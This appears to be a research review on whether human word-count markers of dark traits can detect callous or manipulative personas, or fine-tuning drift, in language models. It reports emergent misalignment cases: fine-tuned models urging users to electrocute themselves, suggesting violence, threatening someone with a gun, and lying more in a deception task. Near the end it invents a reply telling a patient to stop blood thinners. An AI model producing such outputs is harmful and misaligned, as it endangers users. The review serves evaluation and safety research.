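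They made eight variants of each model, 56 in total. They trained three of the eight for one dark trait each and a fourth for all three traits. They trained the other four on the same statements with the opposite answers. They gave each variant the SD3, the empathy questionnaire, the moral dilemmas and the lying task five times. Some of the dilemmas involve a harmful act that serves a greater good, while others involve harm that isn't justified on any common moral view. The lying task included three opportunities to gain by deceiving someone.

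The table shows the averages for the dark variants and the original models, along with what random answers would produce:

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Accepted unjustified harm | Accepted harm for a greater good | Lies out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 22% | 50% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 54% | 71% | 1.43 |
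| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 40% | 68% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 50% | 71% | 1.53 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 | 44% | 72% | 1.44 |
| Random answers | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 50% | 50% | 1.50 |

Training on a few dozen questionnaire answers was enough to change how the models answered other questions. The variants with the opposite training moved the other way and averaged 1.89 on the full SD3.

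The SD3 shares no items with the training data, but some of its statements are almost the same. The narcissism training taught models to disagree with "compliments embarrass me", and the SD3 includes a statement about feeling embarrassed when someone compliments you. Lulla and colleagues stress the lack of shared items and take it as evidence that the models generalised instead of memorising answers. The dilemmas and the lying task are better tests of generalisation because they are less like the training data.

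The dilemma results are fairly convincing. The dark variants accepted more harm of both kinds, but they still accepted it more often when it served a greater good, so they weren't answering at random. The lying results are weaker. The dark variants averaged between 1.43 and 1.62 lies, and a model answering at random would average 1.5. They also told the truth less often when the truth would help the other person, which again brought them closer to chance. The variants may have become more deceptive, or only less consistent. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on such short answers made the models worse at following instructions in general.

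They also gave the models a system prompt (a standing instruction) that described them as research models trained to simulate personality profiles. Some of the effect may therefore come from playing a role on request, as in the explicit faking experiment.

### Why the three traits are hard to tell apart in models

All four kinds of dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait they had been trained on, so labelling each model by its highest score would make them all Machiavellian. The original models also scored highest on this trait, so it may be fairer to use the change in each score, but all four kinds of variant changed most on psychopathy. The Machiavellian variants scored higher on psychopathy than the psychopathic ones (3.86 and 3.58) and reported more enjoyment of other people's suffering.

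Comparing the variants with one another works slightly better. Of the three kinds trained for a single trait, the Machiavellian variants scored highest on Machiavellianism and the narcissistic ones on narcissism. However, the narcissistic variants led on narcissism by only 0.09 points, while the standard deviation within each kind was 0.7 to 1.0 points.

The models may have learned a general disposition to give dark answers, like the common core that some psychologists think underlies all the dark traits. Or the three dispositions may be distinct, but the SD3 can't separate them in models. In either case, these scores couldn't validate a word marker for psychopathy in particular. At best, they could show that the marker correlates with dark traits in general.

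Even that would require new data, because the models only gave ratings and made choices, and wrote no free text in which to count words. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), which steered a model's activations towards dark traits, also tested it with the SD3 and ratings of behaviour in short scenarios. Someone could ask Lulla and colleagues' 56 models to write emails or give advice, but so much training on one-sentence answers might make their prose odd in ways unrelated to character.

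### Three meanings of a "dark" model

A language model could count as dark if it describes itself as dark, acts that way, or seems that way to readers. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers. The model might agree on a questionnaire that most people can be manipulated, yet treat every customer fairly. It might charmingly tell a customer that the refund deadline has passed when it hasn't. Or it might give the correct deadline in a reply that the customer finds contemptuous.

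Self-description is the easiest criterion to apply, and the closest to what researchers use for people. But a marker could match a model's self-description and still be unrelated to its behaviour. Self-descriptions may be useful as an extra warning sign after fine-tuning, but they are too unreliable to be the standard for judging other measures.

Developers care most about how a model behaves. To check a marker against behaviour, researchers could count the marker words in a model's everyday answers and separately record how often the model deceives or harms someone in test scenarios. The scenarios would need a known correct answer, such as the actual deadline for a refund, so that researchers could identify a lie without relying on its tone.

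Word markers could be checked most directly against readers' perceptions, because both are based on the text. Markers would probably also do best on this criterion, since LIWC categories predict observers' ratings of people much better than they predict self-reports.

Contreras has already tested word-based markers for other traits. The number of words in a model's answers correlated at .44 with how verbose people found it, and the number of disclaimers at .41. But a list of words meant to detect refusals correlated at −.42 with how guarded people found the models. The list had seemed a reasonable measure of caution, and without human raters he might not have noticed that models with higher scores on it tended to be rated less guarded.

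The raters should be people, at least at first. LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at .87, about twice as strongly as people's ratings did, so the judges seem to have relied much more on length. For one trait, roughly how engaged and adaptable a model is, the models' self-reports also agreed better with the LLM judges (.53) than with people (.18), so agreement between two automated measures may reflect a shared bias.

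Using perception as the criterion is somewhat circular, because a reader may call a model callous simply because it swears. To reduce this, researchers could count words in one set of answers and have people rate a different set from the same model. They would also need many models. With 25, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant, and Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of that size would take about 50 models.

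A marker that passed this test would indicate that a model comes across as callous, which a shop would want to know. It might miss the model that lies about refunds, because customers who don't know the real deadline might find that model kind.

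## Do the human word markers carry over to text written by models?

A marker that works in people will work in models only if its word category measures the same thing in both kinds of text. Anger words, for instance, must still mostly express anger. The category must also rise and fall with the trait as it does in people. Most of the evidence concerns the Big Five. In those studies, some links between traits and words hold in model text, but others weaken or reverse. The strongest results come from models that researchers instructed to play an extreme character.

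### What transfer requires

A human correlation describes how people differ from one another. With models, a researcher might compare several different models, one model before and after training, or one model playing different characters. A marker could work for one of these comparisons and fail for the others. It helps to split the rate of a word category into parts:

rate = house style + b × trait + c × user's wording + topic and chance

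House style is the rate at which the model uses marker words by default. The slope b is how much that rate changes with the trait, and c is how strongly the model picks up the user's wording. The human evidence carries over if b has the same sign as in people and isn't much smaller. Even then, differences in house style or in what users write could outweigh the trait's effect.

The first condition can fail in ordinary use. For example, a customer-service model that writes "I understand why you're angry" is using an anger word in a sympathetic sentence.

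In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) tested whether emotional cues carry over between human and model text, using trained classifiers instead of word lists. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote tweets that expressed one of ten emotions. A classifier trained on human text recognised emotions fairly well in other human text (F1 = 0.77) but poorly in the models' tweets (0.18). A classifier trained on the models' tweets scored 0.77 on model text and 0.21 on human text. The models therefore expressed emotions consistently, but with different cues from the ones people use.

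This gap probably arises partly because the instructions barred the models from naming the emotion or using a direct synonym, whereas people are free to write that they are sad. In the same study, personality classifiers for Arabic texts showed no such drop after training on people's texts. They scored 0.45 on human text and 0.54 on model text, though neither score is high.

### House style

Developers usually train assistants to be helpful, polite and cautious, which gives their answers a recognisable style. Alsadhan's classifiers distinguished the models' English texts from human ones with an F1 of 0.97, and removing all punctuation lowered this only to 0.92. LIWC's human averages are therefore a questionable baseline for a model's text.

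Pronouns are a good example, because in an assistant's answer they are partly convention. Consider this invented reply:

> I'm sorry about the delay. You should have your refund by Friday, and I'll email you if anything changes.

Three of its 19 words (16%) are "you" or "your", compared with an average of 1.70% in LIWC's human reference texts. The narcissism formula would count this as a sign of narcissism, but any polite answer about a refund is likely to address the customer. Both uses of "I" are just as conventional, since one is in an apology and the other in a promise.

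A constant house style wouldn't matter much if researchers only compared a model with an earlier version of itself. It is a bigger problem when it removes the variation that a marker depends on. Swearing is the best-supported human marker of psychopathy, but a model that has learned never to swear will score zero on that marker however callous its text is.

In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) show that answers written by models can vary much less than answers written by people. They gave four models profiles of simulated people, 471 in each of seven runs, and compared the models' written answers to two dilemmas with those of 473 real adults. In one dilemma, medical advice about a medication conflicts with claims on social media. About 56% of the real people expressed worry about the medication, compared with 86% to 98.5% of the simulated people, depending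 on the run. About 16% of the real people acted on the social media claims without expressing any doubt, compared with at most 1.1% of the simulated people.

Researchers have linked a lack of anxiety words to both narcissism and psychopathy. If nearly every simulated person sounds worried, this marker would do little to distinguish them. The reckless answers, which might have come from the more impulsive people, have almost disappeared too.

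### Prompted personas and caricature

Researchers can restore the variation by telling a model what character to play, and word counts can then distinguish the characters. In an early example, *LLM Agents in Interaction* (Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 two opposite personas. The "creative" persona was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the "analytical" persona was the reverse on all five traits. Each simulated author wrote a personal story of about 800 words, and a simple classifier identified the persona from LIWC counts alone with 98.5% accuracy. The creative personas used more positive-emotion words and fewer negative-emotion words than the analytical ones.

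The 98.5% accuracy is far better than anything LIWC achieves with people, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. In people, all LIWC categories together explain about 5% of the variance in a Big Five trait. Suppose they worked equally well on GPT-3.5's text and each of the five traits contributed independent evidence. To reach 98.5% accuracy, the two personas would have to be about four standard deviations above and below the human average on every trait. Fewer than one person in 10,000 is that extreme on a given trait.

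Frisch and Giulianelli say that their personas are more extreme than real people. Some of the stories also stated the persona's traits outright, with phrases such as "as an extrovert, I am", although the researchers had told the model not to mention its traits.

The effects are also oversized when a prompt changes only one trait. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) told models to be high or low in one Big Five trait and had them chat, negotiate over a refund, agree on which artworks to save from a fire, and comfort someone. They counted only LIWC categories that earlier research had linked to the traits in people. For agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, every difference went in the same direction as in people.

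The size of the differences does not carry over from people to models. Positive-emotion words made up about 10.3% of the agreeable agents' text and 4.6% of the disagreeable agents' text, a gap of 5.7 percentage points. In people, agreeableness correlates with the use of positive-emotion words at only .09. At that strength, someone two standard deviations above the average in agreeableness would use roughly 0.6 percentage points more of these words than someone two standard deviations below it, which makes the models' gap almost ten times as large.

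The rates also barely changed between settings. Swear words made up 1.0% of the disagreeable agents' words in all four, even when they were comforting someone, and agreeable agents used none. The unconscientious agents swore at the same rate as the disagreeable ones, so swearing didn't distinguish the two. An LLM judge, by contrast, rated the personality differences as smaller in the negotiation and the comforting task. The word counts seem to reflect the instruction more than how the agent came across in a given conversation.

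Smaller differences are harder to detect. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on dialogues showing high or low levels of each Big Five trait. They subtracted the original model's parameters from each fine-tuned model's to isolate the change made by training. They could then set all five traits at once by adding several of these changes to the original model at different strengths. They made 128 such models and measured each in two ways. In an interview, the model answered questionnaire items in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers. In a writing task, the model introduced itself in 300 words, and they averaged five LIWC categories for each trait.

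With the best method of combining the changes, the strength the researchers set correlated at .65 with the interview scores and at .30 with the LIWC scores, so the interviews accounted for 42% of the variance and the word counts for 9%. For agreeableness, the two correlations were .64 and .31. When the researchers set the traits with a prompt instead, the correlations were again weaker for LIWC, averaging .29 compared with .83 for the interviews.

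Some of this weakness may be due to the LIWC scores. In 300 words of text, a category with a true rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. As printed, the scoring formula also averages the five categories without reversing any, so negative-emotion words would raise the agreeableness score. Better scoring might give a stronger result. Still, when differences between models are gradual, .30 is a more realistic guide to what word counts can do than 98.5% accuracy.

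The models in this study could also become caricatures. With the low-agreeableness change at its original strength, the model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goal. At double strength, it wrote, "you're just a pawn in my game." A skilled manipulator would probably hide this attitude when introducing themselves.

Models seem especially prone to caricature dark traits. A model told to be narcissistic can draw on the popular belief that narcissists constantly say "I", although the correlation between narcissism and "I" in people is .01. If the model reproduces this stereotype, an experiment with prompted personas could appear to confirm a marker that doesn't work in people. Similarly, a model told to be Machiavellian might talk openly about scheming.

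Separating two prompted personas is also easier than measuring an unprompted disposition. A classifier that separates two personas can use any difference between them, including the traits' own names. A score that measures disposition has to place a model on a scale without a persona prompt, when the differences may be slight.

### Models pick up other people's words

People in conversation tend to drift towards each other's style, and so do models. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took existing dialogues from radio interviews, films and a collection of everyday conversations, and had 16 models replace one of the speakers from the sixth turn on. They then compared how often each reply and the turn before it used nine kinds of function words, such as pronouns and articles. For each kind, the similarity score is:

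similarity = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b)

Here a and b are the two rates. If the user's message contains 10% personal pronouns and the reply 8%, the score is 1 − 2/18, or about .89.

In 44 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, the models' replies resembled the previous turn more than randomly chosen replies did, averaged over the nine kinds of words. The effect was most consistent for personal pronouns, where it was significant in 87.5% of combinations. This makes pronouns harder to interpret as markers of personality, although they are among the most popular candidates. A model may use "I" more often than it did last month only because its users have begun to write more about themselves.

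Models trained further as chat assistants adapted less. House style may again be part of the reason. In 47% of turns, the largest assistant version of Google's Gemma 3 used more conjunctions than the person it had replaced, which made its replies less similar to what came before. All the models were continuing conversations between people, so they may adapt differently when they answer as assistants.

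In a second experiment by Frisch and Giulianelli, each simulated author read a story by an author with the opposite persona before writing its own. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 66%. The creative authors' vocabulary moved towards that of the analytical ones, with more words for sadness and other negative emotions, but their answers to a personality questionnaire stayed about the same.

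A model that mainly deals with angry customers may use more anger words than an identical model that answers questions about gardening.

### When a model rewrites a person's text

Another way to study house style is to have a model edit human writing and see which trait markers it removes. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts by people with known traits. The writers included 2,348 students who had written an essay and completed a Big Five questionnaire.

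Classifiers trained on the original essays predicted personality less well from the polished ones. Their average F1 fell from .658 to .602, with chance at .514, so they lost about two-fifths of their advantage over guessing. After polishing, they also labelled authors as agreeable and open more often, and as extraverted less often. An assistant's style could hide disagreeableness in the same way.

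Some links between traits and words disappeared, at least by the usual test of significance:

| Trait | Links that remained significant | Links that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Swearing, positive emotion | Negative emotion, disgust |
| Conscientiousness | Swearing, anger | Negative emotion |
| Extraversion | Social words, positive emotion | Negative emotion, pronouns |

Some of the losses in the table are smaller than they look. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell only from .064 to .055, just enough to lose significance. A real loss should be visible in the size of the correlation. The correlation between neuroticism and negative-emotion words rose slightly, from .190 to .199.

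Some of the same researchers were more cautious in an earlier paper, *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024). They tested each combination of classifier, model and prompt separately and found that significant drops in accuracy were infrequent. They also used a much stricter threshold for correlations between the 24 word categories and five personality traits, requiring a p-value below about .0004.

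For dark traits, the most encouraging result is that swearing stayed linked to agreeableness and conscientiousness, the two traits that are lowest in psychopathic people. But these essays began with human authors, whose personalities had influenced the choice of words. The study therefore tests whether a model erases a person's markers, and can't show whether the model's own disposition would produce them.

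### Simulated populations

Weatherhead and colleagues came closer to testing the second condition because they directly compared slopes in people and models. Their main trait was cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a tempting first answer. One test question is how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people answer 27, but the correct answer is zero because a hole contains no dirt.

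Each simulated person had a profile with demographic details, Big Five scores and a level of reflection from 0 to 4. The simulated and real people took an existing four-item reflection test and a new one, whose human results were not public when the models were trained. The researchers used LIWC to analyse the responses to the two dilemmas and calculated how much each word category changed with every additional correct answer on the reflection tests.

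In four of the seven runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6, this was impossible. Every simulated person answered every item correctly, whatever level of reflection the profile specified. The other three runs, each with a different model, gave these slopes for the new test:

| Category | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk words | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.085 | 0.023 |
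| Moral language | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.027 | −0.005 |
| Negative emotion | 0.055 | 0.008 | −0.111 | 0.004 |
| Present focus | 0.205 | −0.112 | −0.337 | −0.092 |
| Words that draw distinctions, such as "but" | −0.176 | 0.169 | 0.174 | 0.010 |
| Auxiliary verbs | −0.328 | −0.105 | −0.119 | −0.044 |
| Length in words | 15.8 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Except for length, the slopes are in percentage points. In people, each additional correct answer went with 0.077 percentage points more risk words, so a perfect score went with about 0.3 points more than a score of zero. The slopes for Claude and Gemini were similar, while DeepSeek's was lower and too uncertain to judge.

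None of the models differed significantly from people on moral language, but this does not show that the marker carries over. People's moral language had no detectable link to reflection, so a model that used moral words at random would also have passed this comparison.

Most of the other links did not carry over. Real people with higher scores used more present-focus words, whereas simulated people with higher scores used fewer in all three runs. Present focus is also a term in Yousaf and Kim's psychopathy formula, so the link for at least one category in that formula can reverse in models, although for a different trait. The three runs gave 18 comparisons across the six categories with a link in people. Weatherhead and colleagues judged that the human link carried over in three comparisons, weakened in six, reversed in six and was unclear in three. They did not correct for the number of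 comparisons, but chance alone would produce a false departure in only about one comparison in 20.

The result for risk words also depends on the test. On the older reflection test, the slope was −0.005 in people, so there was no link to reproduce, but it was 0.016 to 0.065 in the models. The models seem to have responded to the two tests as if they were almost the same, since scores on them correlated at .88 to .97 in the three runs, compared with .36 in people.

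This suggests that the models turned the assigned level into a general way of behaving and applied it everywhere. Something similar may happen with dark traits. The models that Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned already blurred the three traits on a questionnaire, and they might blur them even more in their word use.

The simulated people reproduced their assigned Big Five scores closely in all seven runs, including the three in which most of the word links failed. Checking the questionnaire scores therefore wouldn't detect that failure.

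### The test that dark-trait markers still need

None of these studies measured narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism, so any conclusion about dark-trait markers in model text is an extrapolation. The Big Five results make it plausible that a model with a disagreeable persona would use more swearing and hostile words, at least when a prompt asks for that persona. They give much less support to markers such as the past tense or present focus, which also have weaker evidence in people.

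A direct test would need models that differ in how they treat people even though none has been told to play a character. Each model would write ordinary text, such as emails, advice and replies to customers. Researchers would use the human studies to choose the markers and their expected directions in advance. They would then check the markers against the models' conduct and people's ratings.

The sample should include some models that are rude but honest and others that are charming but dishonest. Otherwise rudeness and dishonesty would probably be correlated, and researchers couldn't tell which one a marker had detected.

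Researchers should give every model the same requests in both friendly and hostile wording to estimate how much the user's tone affects each marker. They could also prompt the same models to act narcissistic or psychopathic. A marker that appears only after this prompt is probably part of the stereotype of that personality.

The test would need more than a hundred models to reliably detect even a correlation of .25. A hundred fine-tuned versions of one model would share a writing style, so they wouldn't count as a hundred independent cases. The researchers would need several model families and should check that a marker found in some of them also works in the others.

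Each model would also have to write a lot of text, because swear words are rare. Even in a 10,000-word sample, if a model swears at the average human rate, the standard error is more than a fifth of that rate. For a model that swears a tenth as often, the same relative precision would take around 100,000 words.

The human markers might all fail this test while other words predict callous or deceptive conduct in models. An open-vocabulary search of the same texts could find such words. They could still be useful, but the human studies would not be evidence for them, so they would need to be tested on models not used in the search.

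## Could word markers detect persona drift after fine-tuning?

Testing whether a marker works for language models in general would take many models. A developer who has fine-tuned one model only needs to know whether that model has become more callous or manipulative. Word counts can probably detect a change in the model's wording, but they are less likely to show that its character has changed, and they could miss a model that has become harmful while staying polite.

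### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model far more than intended. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

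Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still harmless. About 20% were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for producing interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs.

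Schreiber and Goldstein asked one of those two, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life. Any reader would notice the difference, but a count of swear words would not detect it, because the threat doesn't contain any.

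### Why one model is easier to test than many people

A developer who has kept the original model can give it and the fine-tuned version the same prompts, as often as they like. Comparing the two sets of outputs largely cancels out the model's house style. A psychologist who studies swearing and psychopathy has less control, because they have to compare different people, who also differ in age, education and what they write about.

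Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much precision this adds. Applied to word rates, the standard error of the average difference between the two versions is:

SE = √((s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of prompts, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the word rate across prompts before and after training, and r is the correlation between the two versions' rates on the same prompts. This correlation is usually positive. For example, both versions will use more anger words when answering a complaint about a neighbour's barking dog than when answering a question about pasta.

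Suppose a developer uses 500 prompts and collects two 200-word answers per prompt from each version of the model. If the rate of anger words has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across prompts and the correlation between the versions' rates (r) is .8, the standard error of the difference between their mean rates is 0.023 points. If each version got different prompts, r would be zero and the standard error would be 0.051 points. The developer would then need five times as many prompts for the same precision.

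Collecting more answers per prompt also helps, because it averages out the randomness in them. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce this randomness, since doing so can change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

### A before-and-after test

A sound test could go like this:

1. Choose the word categories from the human studies, along with the direction in which each should move, before looking at any answers.
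2. Write several hundred prompts. Most should be unrelated to the training data, but some should resemble it.
3. Collect two batches of answers from the original model, one from the fine-tuned model, and one from a control model fine-tuned on similar but harmless data. Use the same settings throughout.
4. For each prompt, subtract the original model's word rate from the fine-tuned model's, then average these differences.
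5. Draw prompts at random from the list, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before, and recompute the average. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the averages gives a confidence interval.
6. Compare the original model's two batches in the same way.
7. Compare the fine-tuned model with the control model.
8. Check whether changes in length or topic explain the result, and correct for the number of categories.

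The prompts matter because misalignment can depend on context. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the prompt included coding-related content, such as a code template. A test that used only everyday questions could miss this. The developer should analyse everyday and coding-related prompts separately, though, since a model that has learned to write bad code may just be repeating that behaviour on the coding-related ones.

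Step 5 draws whole prompts, with all their answers, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Treating them as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence.

The comparison in step 6 should be close to zero, because nothing has changed between the two batches. If it often isn't, the test is faulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same check for ratings of behaviour.

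The control model is necessary because any fine-tuning can change a model. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o score models' answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Training on insecure code lowered one Qwen3 model's score from 93 to 61, but training on secure code also lowered it, to 82. About a third of the drop might have been unrelated to the security flaws. Training GPT-4o itself on secure code raised its score slightly, so each model needs its own control.

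Fine-tuning changes wording even more easily. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary code and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, their statistical test distinguished its output from the original model's more than half the time.

Word counts are especially sensitive to topic. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) note in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that models trained on insecure code tend to answer with code. Code raises the total word count, so every other category makes up a smaller share of it. It can also add misleading words, such as "kill" in advice to kill a frozen process. The developer could remove code before counting and then read the sentences that contain the additional marker words.

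Length alone can also change a score. If a model's answers become twice as long, its narcissism score under Yousaf and Kim's formula rises by 0.69 even if every word rate stays the same.

A developer who tests all 118 LIWC categories that Cerulli and colleagues used should expect about six false alarms at the usual .05 threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction as one remedy. The smallest p-value must be below .05 ÷ 118, the next below .05 ÷ 117, and so on until a p-value misses its cutoff. The library corrects for every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

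Nobody appears to have published a test of this with dark-trait markers. The closest study is *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), in which five OpenAI models each wrote 2,000 fictional reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets. LIWC categories and other simple text features could distinguish between the models, which suggests that word counts can detect when a provider has replaced one model with another. But the study didn't test whether any of the models was more callous than the others, and two different models probably differ more than one model does before and after a little fine-tuning.

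### When only some answers change

Averages are a poor way to detect rare behaviour. Suppose anger words make up 0.5% of a model's text, and fine-tuning doubles that rate in a tenth of its answers. The new average is:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 1.0% = 0.55%

With 200,000 words from each version, and assuming every word is an independent draw, the standard error of the difference is 0.023 percentage points. The increase of 0.05 points is then about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to be significant in a single test. Chance could easily push it below the threshold, and correcting for several categories makes detection harder still:

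| Categories tested | Chance of detecting the change with 200,000 words per version | Words per version for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | about 330,000 |
| 5 | 35% | about 490,000 |
| 118 | 9% | about 800,000 |

These figures use the Bonferroni correction. 800,000 words is 4,000 answers of 200 words each, which many developers could generate. But if only 1% of answers changed, a test of a single category would need about 31 million words from each version. Because anger words cluster, the real requirements would be higher.

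Comparing the whole distribution of scores, as Dima and colleagues did, doesn't necessarily help. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the number of anger words in each answer varies only by chance, the change in this example creates a gap of about 0.03, but with 1,000 answers from each version, the gap has to reach about 0.06 to be significant.

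A judge that reads each answer separately can detect drift much more easily than word counts can if fine-tuning changes only some answers and makes them recognisably harmful. Suppose fine-tuning changes 100 of 1,000 answers, and the judge catches all 100 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The number of flagged answers would rise from about 20 before fine-tuning to 118 after it, which is too large an increase to be chance. Word counts do better when fine-tuning shifts every answer slightly, because a judge may not find any single answer bad enough to flag.

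### Dark triad agreement after harmless training

Drift can occur without harmful training data. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless material, including school maths problems and legal and cybersecurity questions. They compared six training methods and measured how likely each model was to give the narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic answer to statements about itself.

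The main experiment used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and maths problems. With small and medium amounts of training, most shifts were within the margin of error. Clear increases appeared only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and they depended on the method:

| Training method | How it works | Drift at the largest amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to reproduce example answers | Largest increase |
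| Inoculation prompting | The same, but half the prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour, so that the model links such behaviour to the request | Close to supervised fine-tuning |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to prefer good answers to bad ones | Clear increase |
| Conditional fine-tuning | A label in the prompt marks safe and unsafe behaviour | Reduced, but still present |
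| Odds ratio preference optimisation | Combines example answers with a preference for safe over unsafe ones | Virtually none |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | A penalty discourages the model from departing from its original behaviour | Virtually none |

The models drifted less after training on legal questions. Their results on standard tests of toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed largely stable. Vennemeyer and colleagues take this as evidence of a specific change in persona rather than a general decline.

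That interpretation relies on self-description, which often predicts models' behaviour poorly. Long training on maths problems may have changed how the models answer short questions about themselves without making them more manipulative. The study didn't count words in ordinary answers, so it can't show whether a text measure would have detected the shift.

Harmless fine-tuning may also cause some drift, which complicates the choice of a control. If harmful and harmless training both made a model more callous, comparing only the two fine-tuned models would miss the change they have in common. A developer should therefore also report how far each has drifted from the original model.

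### Counting surface features in long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, counted features of models' text, but they studied drift from long conversations, not fine-tuning. They used 57 donated sessions of people working with an AI coding assistant. They copied a session at various points, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and compared its answer with one given after meaningless filler text of the same length.

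One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model would typically answer that it had no preferences after filler, but after hours of real coding it might choose Python and praise its quick feedback. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual cautious assistant. In one long session tested on 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the coding than after the filler.

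To check the judge, Ding and colleagues computed six features directly from the text:

- hedging phrases, such as "as an AI" or "I cannot"
- expressive phrases, such as "I love" or "my favorite"
- whether the answer commits to something on a fixed list, such as Python or Beethoven
- the number of em dashes
- the number of paragraph breaks
- length

They then found the combination of features along which the answers varied most. Answers at one end tended to be the ones the judge had scored as drifted, although the calculation did not use the judge's scores. Simple counts can therefore track a change in how a model presents itself, at least when researchers design them around known habits of models, such as saying "as an AI", which studies of narcissists would not have suggested counting.

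The size of the drift is much less certain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points, but five judges disagreed even about its direction. When the researchers combined the scores of two of them, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. This disagreement is a good reason to have measures that don't depend on a judge. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked drift through activations, also found that coding conversations generally stayed stable, though its conversations were much shorter.

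Ding and colleagues say they measure the style of the answers, not an underlying persona, and several of their results support this caution. Parts of unrelated sessions caused a similar shift, so the particular history of a session mattered little. The session they gave to all 23 models came from Claude, so most of the models were continuing another model's conversation and may have picked up its style. A short reminder restored the usual answers in nearly all the models, but it included an explicit statement that they had no aesthetic preferences, which is what the judge was looking for.

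None of this gives the models darker personalities. A model that says it likes Python is no more callous than one that denies having preferences. But someone who ran the same kind of test with LIWC might see more uses of "I" and fewer tentative words, and wrongly conclude that the model had become narcissistic.

### When wording and character come apart

Suppose a shop fine-tunes its model on chats by an employee who swears a lot. The model may start writing "damn, that's annoying, let me fix it" while still giving customers the right refunds. Its swearing score would rise sharply, and so would its psychopathy score under Yousaf and Kim's formula. A control model trained on another employee's chats wouldn't solve this, because the two sets of chats differ in style as well as in content.

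Style also seems to account for much more of the change during fine-tuning than alignment does. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an analysis by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour and deteriorated last, after changes in style had peaked. If that is typical, most of the differences a sensitive text measure detects will not be changes in alignment.

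Missing a harmful model because it sounds pleasant is the more dangerous error. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Some of the advice was obviously wrong, such as telling people never to see a doctor, while some was subtly wrong and included more technical detail. The subtle advice produced slightly more misalignment on average, perhaps partly because the obvious errors led to more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers didn't count as misaligned. Models trained on the subtle advice were also less likely to recommend anything illegal.

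Consider this invented answer to a patient who takes a blood thinner:

> You can stop taking the tablets once you feel well. Many patients do this, and your doctor will understand.

Advice that could kill someone may not contain any swear words, anger words or insults. A model that gave such advice in every answer might have the same dark-trait scores as a careful model.

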